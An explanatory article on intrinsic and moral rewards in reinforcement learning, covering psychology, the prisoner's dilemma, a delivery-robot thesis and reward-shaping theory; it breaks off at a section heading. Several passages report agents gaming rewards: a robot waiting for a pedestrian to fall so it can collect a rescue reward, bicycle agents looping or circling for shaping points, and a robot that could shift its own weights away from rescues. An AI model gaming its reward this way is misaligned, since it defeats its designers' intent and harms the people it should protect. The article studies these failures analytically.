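# Intrinsic rewards in reinforcement learning and their use for giving agents values

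## What intrinsic and extrinsic rewards are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. The designer scores how well the program is doing but does not tell it what to do. Researchers call a reward extrinsic if it measures success at the task, such as the number of points in a video game. An intrinsic reward is a score that the designer builds in to reward a kind of behaviour or outcome for its own sake, such as reaching places the program has not seen before, sharing gains fairly with other players, or not betraying a partner. Much of the early work on intrinsic rewards concerned curiosity. More recently, researchers have written moral rules and social preferences into the reward as a way to give a program values.

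### How reinforcement learning works

The learning program is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a number. The rule that produces this number is the reward function. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, compares the component that applies this rule to a critic rather than a teacher, because it scores the action without indicating what a better one would have been. The reward function also defines the agent's problem, so the same learning algorithm will learn to do something else if the reward function changes.

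An agent's rule for choosing actions in each situation is its policy. Learning consists in adjusting the policy so that the agent collects more reward over the whole future, which can mean giving up some reward now. The quantity to increase is the return, the sum of rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% of the same reward today.

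Rewards are rare in many tasks. In backgammon, for example, the agent gets no reward until someone wins, and by then it is hard to tell which earlier moves helped. Most algorithms handle this by having the agent learn a value function, which estimates the return it can expect from each state onwards. A good early move raises this estimate immediately, so the algorithm can reinforce the move without waiting for the win. Barto gives the example of TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program that learned this way.

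An intrinsic reward usually enters this scheme by addition:

total reward = extrinsic reward + λ × intrinsic reward

The intrinsic weight λ sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. Suppose an agent in a maze earns an extrinsic reward of 10 for reaching the exit and an intrinsic reward of 1 for each room it enters for the first time. At λ = 0.5, each new room adds half a point, so twenty new rooms are worth as much as the exit, ignoring discounting. At λ = 0, the agent's only reason to explore is to find the exit, and at λ = 5, two new rooms are worth as much as the exit.

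The learning algorithm receives only the sum of the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, so it treats a point for exploring the same as a point for escaping. Barto recounts that Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed some of the first curious agents in 1991, considered this a strength because curiosity then needs no separate mechanism. But because the algorithm treats all rewards alike, how it works doesn't explain what makes a reward intrinsic, so we need to look at where the word "intrinsic" comes from.

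### From Harlow's monkeys to Deci's puzzles

Two theories dominated the psychology of motivation in the mid-twentieth century. B. F. Skinner held that behaviour depends on its rewarding consequences, such as food or money. Clark Hull traced all behaviour to bodily drives like hunger, thirst and pain, or to things that an animal has learned to associate with relief from them. Neither theory easily explained play. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at complicated mechanical puzzles without a reward, and he proposed that they had a drive to manipulate things. Singh, Lewis and colleagues trace the term "intrinsically motivated" to Harlow's paper in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, and they list other findings that Hull's theory also struggled to explain. Hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before eating, and rats would cross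 an electrified grid to reach a new space. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window.

One could add a drive for each of these, but Robert White argued in 1959 that this would stretch the concept of a drive too far. Unlike eating, which ends hunger, exploring doesn't make up a deficit in the body and has no such end point. White instead proposed a general need to affect one's surroundings.

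The definitions now in common use come from Richard Ryan and Edward Deci. Their 2000 paper *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* defines intrinsic motivation as doing something because it is "inherently interesting or enjoyable", and extrinsic motivation as doing it because it leads to a separable outcome, such as a grade or a wage.

Deci tested how extrinsic rewards affect intrinsic motivation in experiments published in 1971, which Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019) describe in *Beyond Reinforcement*. In the first, 24 people worked on three-dimensional puzzles in three sessions on different days. Deci paid one group $1 for each puzzle they solved in the second session only, and never paid the other group. In the middle of each session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes, with magazines and more puzzles available, and Deci recorded how long each person kept working on the puzzles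 unasked. This time fell in both groups between the first session and the last, but it fell further in the paid group. The difference was only marginally significant, and Ryan and colleagues call the study underpowered by any modern standard. A third experiment, which used praise instead of money, found no such loss. Ryan and Deci cite a later meta-analysis they co-authored as confirming that nearly every kind of expected, tangible reward for performance undermines intrinsic motivation, though they also say the issue has been hotly debated.

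Deci's evidence suggests that the two motivations may not add up in people, although the psychologists he was arguing against assumed that they do. In the reward formula, the designer adds the two terms, and nothing in the formula makes the intrinsic term shrink when an extrinsic one is present. The computational idea therefore uses the psychologists' word without their claims about human motivation, and findings about people paid to solve puzzles do not carry over to agents without separate evidence.

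### Inside or outside, innate or learned, task or not

Extrinsic rewards are often said to come from outside and intrinsic ones from within. *Improving the Survival Time of Multiagents in Social Dilemmas*, published in 2022, still defines them this way. Singh and colleagues reject this distinction because every reward signal an animal gets comes from inside the animal. Food is an object in the world, but the signal that reinforces eating comes from the brain, and its strength depends on how hungry the animal is. And the pleasure Harlow's monkeys took in their puzzles depended on something outside them, a puzzle in the cage. Both kinds of reward therefore depend on information from inside and outside the body. Singh and colleagues prefer to treat the "agent" of reinforcement learning as only the part of an animal or robot that learns from reward. The machinery that computes the reward belongs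 to that part's environment, even though it is in the same body.

Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, make the same point with a child doing homework. If he works to avoid punishment by his parents, his motive is external and extrinsic. If he works because he wants a certain job when he grows up, his motive is internal, since nobody is pressing him, but still extrinsic, because the homework is a means to something else. Only a child who does his mathematics for fun has an intrinsic motive.

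Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built in both intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. Another proposal, which follows from Hull's theory, is that extrinsic rewards are innate and intrinsic rewards are learned. On this view, a child could come to enjoy exploring only because it had so often led to food or comfort. The evidence is against this, because children explore very soon after birth, before there has been time for many such pairings. A learned reward also fades unless the thing it predicts keeps following it, and the appeal of exploring does not. In a reinforcement learning agent, the counterpart of a learned reward is the value function, which learns to predict both intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. Both kinds of reward are in the reward function from the start.

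One can call a reward extrinsic if it scores the outcome the designer wants and intrinsic if it scores something else. This is close to Ryan and Deci's definition. Singh and colleagues accept the idea behind it but deny that it yields a sharp boundary. They argue from evolution, where the measure of success is reproduction. Strictly speaking, no animal is rewarded for reproductive success itself. Animals find food, sex and play rewarding because ancestors with those tastes left more descendants. Eating contributes to reproduction through a short, reliable chain of causes, while play does so through a long, uncertain one, and Singh and colleagues find no other feature that consistently separates the two. They therefore call the difference "one of degree": the more directly a rewarded behaviour serves the measure of success, the more extrinsic the reward. They support this with simulations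 in which a computer searched for the reward function that led learners to collect the most food. The best reward functions also rewarded behaviour that did not directly provide food.

Barto, a co-author of that work, compares this to the difference between basic and applied research. The two differ in how soon they bring practical benefits, but a visitor to a laboratory would struggle to tell which was being done from the activity alone.

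Unlike evolution, an engineer designing an agent can write down the measure of success. If a game has a score, anyone can check whether a given term in the reward is the score or an addition to it. We can therefore still separate task rewards from added ones, but only by convention and relative to a stated measure. Inspecting a reward by itself doesn't show whether it is intrinsic. A reward for opening boxes is extrinsic if the job is to open boxes, and intrinsic if the job is to find food and boxes sometimes contain it.

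Oudeyer and Kaplan try to replace the continuum with a sharp distinction based on what the reward is computed from. Following the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, they count a reward as intrinsic only if it depends on comparing pieces of information with one another, for example to judge whether something is new, surprising or more complex than what came before, regardless of what the information means. By this definition, a drive to seek out surprises is intrinsic, and a drive to find food or water is not. The definition is clear and suits research on curiosity, but it excludes rewards for fairness or for keeping promises, because these have to refer to what an action means for somebody. Psychologists have not settled the matter either. Morris, Grehl and colleagues (2022), in *On what motivates us*, describe intrinsically and extrinsically motivated behaviour as computationally similar, in that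 both seek reward and avoid punishment, and complain of a lack of consensus about the intrinsic kind.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the work on moral rewards uses one small game, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, use the following points, with player A's given first:

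| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Whatever B does, A gains a point by defecting, and the same holds for B. If both players reason this way, they each get 1 point when they could have had 3.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet round after round, so each has to consider how its choice now can affect how the other treats it later. A classic strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It answers a single defection with one defection, then cooperates again once the other player does. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates collects 30 points. A player who always defects collects 13, with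 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. A player who alternates, starting with a defection, collects 20.

The discount factor determines whether a selfish agent has reason to take this into account. In a game with no fixed end, always cooperating with tit-for-tat returns 3/(1 − γ), and always defecting returns 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating has the higher return when γ is greater than 1/3, and comparing it with alternating between cooperation and defection gives the same threshold. A selfish agent that looks far enough ahead can therefore cooperate with tit-for-tat without any moral reward, so cooperative play in an experiment does not by itself show that a moral reward had an effect.

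### "Intrinsic" as a word for moral rewards

Tennant and colleagues train language models on this game with rewards that they call intrinsic. They contrast these with the common way to adjust a language model's behaviour, which is to collect human ratings of its answers, fit a second model that predicts the ratings, and use the predictions as the reward. That method brings in the raters' values only implicitly, whereas Tennant and colleagues write values into the reward explicitly. One of their rewards expresses a rule, as in duty-based (deontological) ethics. The agent loses 3 points if it defects against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise gets 0. Another follows utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise everyone's total welfare, and gives the agent the sum of both players' points.

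A third version combines the rule with the game and fits the formula exactly. The extrinsic reward is the agent's own points, the intrinsic reward is the penalty of 3, and λ is 1. Suppose the opponent cooperated last time. If the opponent cooperates again, the agent gets 4 − 3 = 1 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the opponent defects, the agent gets 1 − 3 = −2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. The penalty makes cooperating the better choice in both cases, even for an agent that cares only about the present round. If the opponent defected last time, no penalty applies, and such an agent does better to defect.

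The agent trained on the rule alone, by contrast, gets no points from the game, so there is no extrinsic reward for the intrinsic one to add to. The only other term is a penalty for answers that are not legal moves. Here "intrinsic" describes the source of the reward, a principle that the designer wrote, rather than its role as an addition to another reward.

This usage differs somewhat from the older ones. On Singh and colleagues' scale, a penalty for betrayal belongs near the extrinsic end if the designer wants an agent that does not betray, because the penalty directly measures what the designer wants. Ryan and Deci would probably not call the human equivalent intrinsic either. They consider a student who studies because she believes it matters for her career to be extrinsically motivated, even if she came to that belief freely, because she does not study for enjoyment. Someone who keeps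 a promise because it is right, and not because it is fun, looks like a similar case. Ryan and Deci use the term internalization for the process by which a person takes in a value from outside, and they treat it as a matter of degree, from mere compliance to personal commitment. Internalization is arguably a better analogy for what the designers of moral rewards are attempting than Harlow's monkeys are.

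### Three things called value

The word "value" also has three senses that are easy to confuse. A value function is a learned estimate of future return and has no moral content. If an agent with γ = 0.9 has settled into mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat, and its reward is its own points, an accurate value function will assign that state 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. A moral value is something a person holds to be good or right, such as not betraying those who have cooperated with you, and a moral reward is an attempt to express it as a number. People also use "an agent's values" to mean what the agent cares about after training, which is to say the aims that best explain its choices, including choices in situations that training never covered.

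The reward function does not determine what an agent cares about in this last sense. For example, three different agents would never incur the rule-based penalty: one that cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, one that cooperates with everybody, and one that has merely learned to answer "action1", if that is the label for cooperating. All three receive the highest available reward, which is zero, so the reward does not favor any of them over the others.

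One has to study an agent to find out what it cares about. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks and did the one they chose. The larger the gap between the ratings, the more likely a model was to choose the higher-rated task. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average. Higher ratings also correlated moderately with better performance (0.33 to 0.41). Nahum and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if motivated, not that they have inner experience. They did not vary the models' training, so their results cannot link any of these preferences to a particular reward.

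## The choices in designing an intrinsic reward

A designer who wants to write a value into a reward has to decide what the reward scores, what must be observed to compute it, how often the agent receives it and how much weight it has relative to the task reward. The designer also has to decide whether the reward is written by hand or produced by some other process, and whether to add it to the task reward or keep it separate. Dargasz's (2025) master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, works through many of these choices using the example of a delivery robot.

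In Dargasz's simulation, a robot on a small grid has to carry a package across a river over a narrow bridge. People walking nearby sometimes fall into the water by accident, and the robot may push someone in if it collides with them on the bridge. People in the water soon drown unless the robot pulls them out. The extrinsic reward is 1 for reaching the delivery point and 0 otherwise. The robot also has a moral duty not to push people off the bridge and another to rescue people from the water. These duties can conflict, for example when someone is drowning and a bystander on the bridge blocks the way.

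### What the reward scores

The duty not to push people can enter the reward as a penalty on an act:

act penalty = −1 for each step the robot takes on the bridge while someone else is on it, otherwise 0

It can also enter as a penalty on an outcome:

outcome penalty = −1 when the robot pushes someone into the water, otherwise 0

The act penalty is easy to check, and it applies even when a careless robot happens to do no harm. But it does not penalise harm caused by acts the designer did not list. A real robot could send someone into the river without doing the penalised act, by blocking the end of the bridge or leaving its package where people trip over it. The penalty also discourages harmless conduct, such as following a pedestrian at a safe distance.

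The outcome penalty covers every way of pushing someone in, but it permits recklessness. Dargasz trained part of the robot's control system on a penalty of this kind. The robot still walked onto the bridge when people were there, because it lost reward only for an actual push. If a collision pushes someone in only half the time, the robot loses half a point per collision on average, which may be less than it gains by crossing sooner.

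Rewarding good outcomes can give an agent a reason to cause harm or wait for it to happen. In Dargasz's simplest version, the robot gets −1 for pushing a person into the water and +1 once everyone is out, so pushing someone in and pulling them out again adds up to zero before discounting. If the designer doubled the reward for rescue to stress its importance, the robot could gain reward by pushing people in and rescuing them. One robot that Dargasz trained on a weighted sum of the rewards did not do this, but it learned where a certain pedestrian always fell and waited there for the accident before making its delivery. It had no way to warn anyone in this simulation. A real robot with the same reward would have no reason to warn people even if it could, since it would earn a point for a rescue and nothing for preventing an accident.

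A reward can also score how everybody fares, whoever caused it. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, list several such rewards for two-player games. Besides the sum of both players' points, they include the lower of the two scores, and a measure of equality:

equality reward = 1 − |own points − other's points| / (own points + other's points)

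In the prisoner's dilemma, this reward is 1 if both players cooperate or both defect, and 0 if one exploits the other. An agent trained on it alone has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, even though both players do better when they cooperate. On the bridge, a similar reward would be as high with everyone in the river as with everyone dry. The sum of everyone's welfare avoids this problem but ignores who is harmed, so it can favour pushing in one bystander to reach two people who are drowning.

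With a language model, the designer can also score what the model writes, including the reasons it gives. Constitutional AI, which Tennant and colleagues discuss, comes close to this. A second model judges answers by written principles, for example by picking the more ethical of two responses, and its judgements become the reward. A model rewarded for its stated reasons may learn to write good ones without acting on them, so the designer has to check its actions separately.

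### What it must observe, and how often the agent receives it

The outcome penalty requires detecting that a person is in the water and that the robot pushed them. A simulation has this information, but a real robot would have to infer it from its sensors. Dargasz notes that a robot learning its duties from reward also needs each person's status in its description of the situation. Otherwise, it could not distinguish between two situations that call for different conduct.

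Such a definition is easy to get wrong. The formula for the rescue reward in Dargasz's simulation rewards the robot if someone was in the water before its move and nobody is in the water afterwards. But the simulation removes drowned people from the map, so the formula, read literally, also rewards the robot when the last person in the water drowns. The program evidently does not do this, because in tests with random drowning the reported rewards match the number of people the robot reached in time.

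Other people's interests are harder to observe than their positions. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) proposes an agent that uses its own past experience to imagine how its actions would affect others, so it doesn't need an outside signal about everybody's welfare. This should work best when the others resemble the agent. A robot that cannot drown, for example, could not learn from its own experience that water is dangerous to people.

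The delivery reward arrives only once per trip. In training, Dargasz used a discount factor of 0.9, so a delivery twenty steps away counts for only 12% of its full value. More frequent rewards would give the robot more to learn from, but they can change what it aims for. Suppose the robot lost 0.1 points for every step that somebody spent in the water. It would have a reason to hurry, but the losses would also stop when the person drowned, so the robot would lose fewer points from a quick death than from a slow rescue.

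A reward given only at the end of a task doesn't specify how the agent should complete it. Dargasz's robot received its rescue reward only once nobody remained in the water, and it learned to save the nearest person first, although it was supposed to start with whoever had fallen in earliest. In one scenario, it pushed someone off the bridge on its way to a rescue, then saved that person before the one it had set out for.

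When training episodes end also matters. In one layout, an episode ended as soon as the robot delivered its package, so it could no longer earn any reward for a rescue. The robot learned to walk around the delivery point, even when standing next to it, if someone was still in the water. Dargasz attributes this to the training setup and says that a robot making deliveries all day should not behave this way.

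### How much it counts

If the intrinsic weight λ is too low, the task reward can outweigh the moral penalty. At λ = 0.5, the robot loses half a point for pushing someone in and gains one point for a delivery, so if it cannot deliver without pushing, it gains half a point overall by doing so.

Dargasz used an algorithm by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues to compute the lowest weight at which the best policy always puts the moral duties first. Such a weight exists whenever some policy fulfils the duties, and *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) also relies on this result. When the robot always began from the same position, a weight of 0.53 was enough. When it could begin anywhere, the weight rose to 3.56. The hardest case was a robot that was about to deliver its package and had to turn back to rescue someone. Discounting explains much of the difference. If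 a rescue is ten steps away and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the rescue reward is discounted to 35% of its value. If we ignore any later delivery, the weight has to be about 2.9 before turning back is worth more than delivering now.

Dargasz then trained a robot with a weight of 3.45, slightly below the computed minimum. In 1,000 test episodes, it still made every delivery, pushed nobody, and carried out a rescue in all 874 episodes in which someone fell in. But both the weight and the training were specific to the layout. A robot trained with a weight of 1.95 on a map with a dangerous spot on the shore rescued people in all 877 episodes that called for it. On a map with the dangerous spot on a bridge, it did so in only 61 of 791. Dargasz had to compute a new weight, 2.2, and train a new robot.

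A weight can also be too high. In another layout, someone is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The robot can go straight to them or take a slightly longer route that passes the delivery point. It goes straight to them because the weight was set to put moral duties strictly first. Most people would probably accept the small detour, and Dargasz treats the strict priority as an assumption open to debate.

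The weight need not stay fixed. Yang (2024), in *Innate-Values-driven Reinforcement Learning Based Cognitive Modeling*, computes the reward as a sum of several needs, each multiplied by a weight that the agent learns to adjust to its situation. In one of Yang's algorithms, the agent chooses its action and weights together to maximize expected reward. This may suit an agent that has to balance its own needs, but it is a poor fit for moral duties, because a robot that can choose its weights to increase its reward can put more weight on deliveries whenever a rescue would be inconvenient.

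A designer could instead fix a schedule for the moral weight in advance, for example starting it high and lowering it to zero later in training. The robot could not tamper with this schedule. But if it continued learning after the weight reached zero, nothing in its reward would stop it from forgetting what it had learned about its duties.

### Who writes the reward

Dargasz wrote the bridge rewards by hand. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, argue that this is often difficult because users have only an implicit understanding of what they want. They propose learning the reward function from the user instead. For the robot, one could show people pairs of recorded trips and ask which they prefer. People would probably prefer trips where the robot doesn't walk right up to others on the bridge, even if no designer had thought to penalize this.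 But if few of the recordings show anyone in the water, the learned reward will be unreliable for rescues.

Another option is to search automatically for a reward function, as Singh and colleagues did in simulations of food gathering. The search needs a measure of success, and food is easy to count. To search for a reward function for a moral value, however, the designer would first have to write down a measure of moral success, which is the problem the search was supposed to solve.

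Tennant and colleagues arrange methods for giving machines moral values on a scale from top-down to bottom-up. In a purely top-down system, people state the rules and impose them. In a purely bottom-up system, the machine infers values from human behaviour or judgements, without any stated principles. Training language models on human ratings, a common practice, is near the bottom-up end.

The case for the top-down approach is that anyone can read the rules, and a regulator can check whether the machine follows them. But whoever writes the rules has to anticipate situations nobody has seen yet. Tennant and colleagues give the example of Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being, where "harm" means different things in different settings. Rules can also contradict each other. In one of Asimov's stories, a robot stops doing its job because two laws conflict, and this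 puts its human colleagues in danger.

Bottom-up learning can pick up preferences that people find hard to put into words. For example, training on human ratings has made language models less toxic without anyone defining toxicity for every possible sentence. Tennant and colleagues also report an argument by the philosopher Peter Railton that moral learning may be harder to remove if it is part of an agent's training from the start rather than added later. The drawbacks are that learning takes a lot of experience, raters may disagree, someone may tamper with the data, and the agent may find ways to score well without doing what was intended.

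Tennant and colleagues favour a hybrid, in which people state the principle and the agent learns by trial and error how to act on it. Their examples differ in how much they leave to learning. At the stricter end, a program based on formal logic removes forbidden actions from the agent's options. Moral rewards like those for the prisoner's dilemma leave more to learning. Constitutional AI leaves the most, because its principles are in plain English but it is hard to see how the trained model connects them to its answers.

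Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, propose combining hand-written moral rewards with a reward model learned from people. They consider hand-written rewards transparent and cheap, since no one has to collect ratings, but simple and inflexible. Learned rewards can adapt to different users, but they are costly and hard to inspect or control. The written principles would provide a common foundation, and the learned part would fit the agent to its users. For example, the robot's rule against pushing people might be fixed, while each town decides how much room the robot should leave pedestrians.

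This is an argument for a research direction, and the designer still has to decide how to weight the learned reward against the written one. If the users of the bridge mostly care about fast delivery, the two rewards will conflict, and the result will depend on that weighting. The hybrid is more convincing where the learned reward only decides questions that the written principles don't answer.

### Adding, separating and constraining

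Adding a moral reward to the task reward is one of several ways to make an agent behave ethically. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, describes work that treats ethical conduct as an additional objective, as a constraint, or as equivalent to the benefit of a group. It recommends that researchers now treat these techniques as established and focus on how to represent ethics in them.

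A designer can keep an agent's objectives separate by giving it a list of rewards, one for each objective, instead of a single number. Over 1,000 episodes in an early test of a different robot, Dargasz recorded 1,000 points for deliveries, 631 for rescues and −44 for pushing people. The total is 1,587, but a robot that pushed nobody and made 44 fewer rescues would score the same. With separate scores, the designer can tell these robots apart. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends this approach partly because it lets the designer require a minimum score for each moral value and keep a range of policies available in case priorities change.

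When the scores are kept separate, someone still has to choose among policies that are each better on some scores and worse on others. Many methods make this choice by adding up weighted scores, which again requires choosing the weights.

A constraint puts a limit on the moral cost and lets the agent maximise the task reward within it. The duty not to push people then becomes:

maximise the delivery reward, subject to: people pushed into the water ≤ 0

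No delivery is valuable enough to justify an exception to this rule. But the rule does not require the robot to help anyone, so the robot may walk past someone who is drowning. Dargasz considers adding a second constraint that nobody may drown. If both limits are zero, the robot may have no permitted action when the duties conflict. Allowing one drowning would avoid the deadlock, but then the first death would carry no penalty.

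Some duties cannot be expressed as constraints that forbid bad events. Suppose people in the water cannot drown but cannot get out by themselves. The robot should rescue them eventually, but waiting never definitely breaks this duty, because the robot could still rescue them later. Such a constraint therefore cannot stop it from putting off the rescue forever.

A common way to enforce a constraint is a shield, a filter that blocks forbidden actions before the agent can carry them out. Adding a shield can make a policy fail if the policy was trained without it. Dargasz trained a delivery robot on a map with two bridges, one permanently blocked by a bystander. Without a shield, the robot learned to take the blocked bridge because it was shorter. When the shield was then switched on, the robot kept trying to enter that bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. When Dargasz trained it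 with the shield in place, it used the other bridge and delivered every time.

A shield also depends on a good estimate of risk. Dargasz's shield blocked any action that a neural network scored above 0.8 for the danger of pushing someone in. In the training simulation, every collision pushed the person in. If only half did, an accurate score would presumably be about 0.5, and the shield would no longer block collisions.

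### Moral reasons outside the reward

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, want to take moral decisions out of the reward. They object that a moral reward assumes the moral quality of an action can be expressed as a number, and that the designer must then decide how to weigh that number against the task. An agent that acts on its estimate of the highest reward also cannot explicitly justify what it did. Dargasz adds that rewards score outcomes and so favour consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong.

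The last objection is weaker than it looks because a reward can depend on the act itself, as the act penalty does, although which rules a reward can express is partly a mathematical question. The objection about trade-offs is stronger. Once the designer combines a penalty for pushing with a reward for rescue, their relative sizes determine which duty takes priority in every conflict, including conflicts the designer never considered.

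Baum and colleagues instead give the robot rules that link facts to duties. If there is a person on the bridge, the robot has a reason not to push them, and if someone is drowning, it has a reason to rescue them. At each step, the robot checks which of these facts hold and whether one action can satisfy all the resulting duties. If none can, it follows the higher-ranked rule, or picks at random if it has not learned a ranking. A "moral judge", which can be a person or a program, corrects the robot by naming the duty it neglected and the fact that created that duty. The robot then adds the rule if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above the rules it had acted on.

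The 2024 paper left evaluating this design to future work. Dargasz later built a version in which the judge taught the robot to rank rescue above not pushing. This robot earned the scores of 1,000, 631 and −44. It made every delivery and carried out a rescue in all 631 episodes in which someone ended up in the water. Its 44 pushes all occurred in the 44 episodes in which its duties conflicted, so each had a stated reason.

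Yet the robot trained on the weighted sum did not push anyone. It had learned that a drowning person would survive long enough for it to wait one step and let the bystander move on. Waiting reduced the reward for the rescue by about a tenth, while a push subtracted a full point. The reason-based robot had only a fixed ranking, so it went ahead without waiting.

Dargasz also tested the reason-based robot in a version where chance decided who drowned and who fell when pushed. Every episode began with the duties in conflict. With a 10% risk of drowning at each step, the robot completed 761 rescues in 1,000 episodes and pushed the bystander into the water 456 times. At a 30% risk, it completed only 413 rescues but still pushed the bystander into the water 450 times. Dargasz defends the ranking on the grounds that the judge did not know these odds, but acknowledges that the results may make people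 question it. A person who learned that the rescue would probably fail might well decide to wait.

This design still uses rewards. The rules require the robot to rescue someone, but it learns how through reinforcement learning, and its shield learns from a penalty what counts as a danger of pushing. The habits of walking onto an occupied bridge and of rescuing the nearest person first both originated in this robot. The judge, a program in these tests, kept sending corrections for both habits, but the robot ignored them because it already had the right rules.

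## What can be proved about added rewards

Each test on the bridge covers one layout and one robot. Some results about added rewards apply far more widely because they follow from how an agent adds up its rewards. They establish when an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged, how large the reward must be to change that policy, and which aims no reward can express. A theorem also covers rewards that only approximate what the designer wants, as rewards for moral values usually do.

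### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add reward to make learning faster, which is called reward shaping. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a theorem on when this is safe. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, shows the danger with a small example. A bicycle stands in a row of four positions with a goal at the end. It gets 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for every other move, with no discounting. To guide the bicycle, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now gains 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back again. It can repeat this without limit, eventually collecting more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

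In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng and colleagues' solution is to assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to add this reward when the agent moves from s to a new state s′:

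F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, the four positions could have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move forward then adds 3 points and a move back subtracts 3. An agent that goes forward and back loses 2 points in total, as it did before the designer added these rewards.

The same cancellation happens over any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

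The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to Φ(s₂), Φ(s₃) and every later potential. After n steps, all that remains is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first part shrinks towards zero and leaves −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Klassen derives the result from the equation that defines the optimal value function, and adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. Without discounting, the argument holds only if every episode ends and all episodes end at the same potential.

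The lecture notes *Inverse RL* point out that this is the only form of added reward with the guarantee if the designer can't assume anything about how the environment responds to actions. Any other added term changes the best policy in at least one environment. Even adding the same number to every reward can change it. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, notes that this is harmless only if every possible run from a given state has the same length. For example, if the bicycle's designer added 2 points to every step, the bicycle would earn a point per step for as long as it stayed away from the goal.

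The guarantee limits what shaping can achieve. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with different estimates of how good each action is. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that, for algorithms that adjust the policy directly, a potential-based reward leaves the average adjustment unchanged and can make individual adjustments noisier. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginal gains in learning speed, although the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them.

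This guarantee is undesirable for a moral reward, which is meant to change what the agent does. Suppose the delivery robot gets a potential of −1 while someone it has pushed is in the water and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The robot loses 0.9 points for the push, but gains 0.9 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.1 points for every later step that the person stays in the water. Discounted back to the moment of the push, these gains add up to 0.9, cancelling the penalty. A robot that would have pushed someone to deliver sooner therefore still has just as much reason to do it.

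A reward meant to change what the agent aims at can't come with a proof that it leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer instead needs to prove that the best policy under the new reward is the intended one. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, distinguish rewards that define a task from rewards that serve as "bread crumbs" on the way to it, and compare this to the distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic rewards. Moral rewards do not fit the comparison well, because they are meant to redefine the task.

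Designers often confuse rewards that measure the outcomes people care about with hints that help the agent learn. Knox reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning and found shaping in 13, such as rewards for keeping to the centre of the lane. He examined eight of those 13 closely. None used a recognised safe method of shaping, and only two acknowledged that they were shaping. He recommends first writing a reward that measures the outcomes people care about, and only then adding hints as a separate term. A penalty for hitting pedestrians would go in the first part, and a reward for staying in the lane would probably go in the second.

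The separation also matters for automatic methods. Gupta and colleagues use a program that adjusts the weight of the added reward to find the policy with the highest return on the original reward. This is a sensible safeguard for hints, because the program can reduce the weight of a bad hint to zero. But if the original reward is for deliveries and the added reward is a moral penalty, the program would tend to remove the penalty whenever the penalty reduced deliveries.

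### How large a moral reward must be

The prisoner's dilemma is simple enough that we can calculate how large a moral reward must be to change the agent's choice. The thresholds below come from arithmetic on Tennant and colleagues' payoff table and are not published results.

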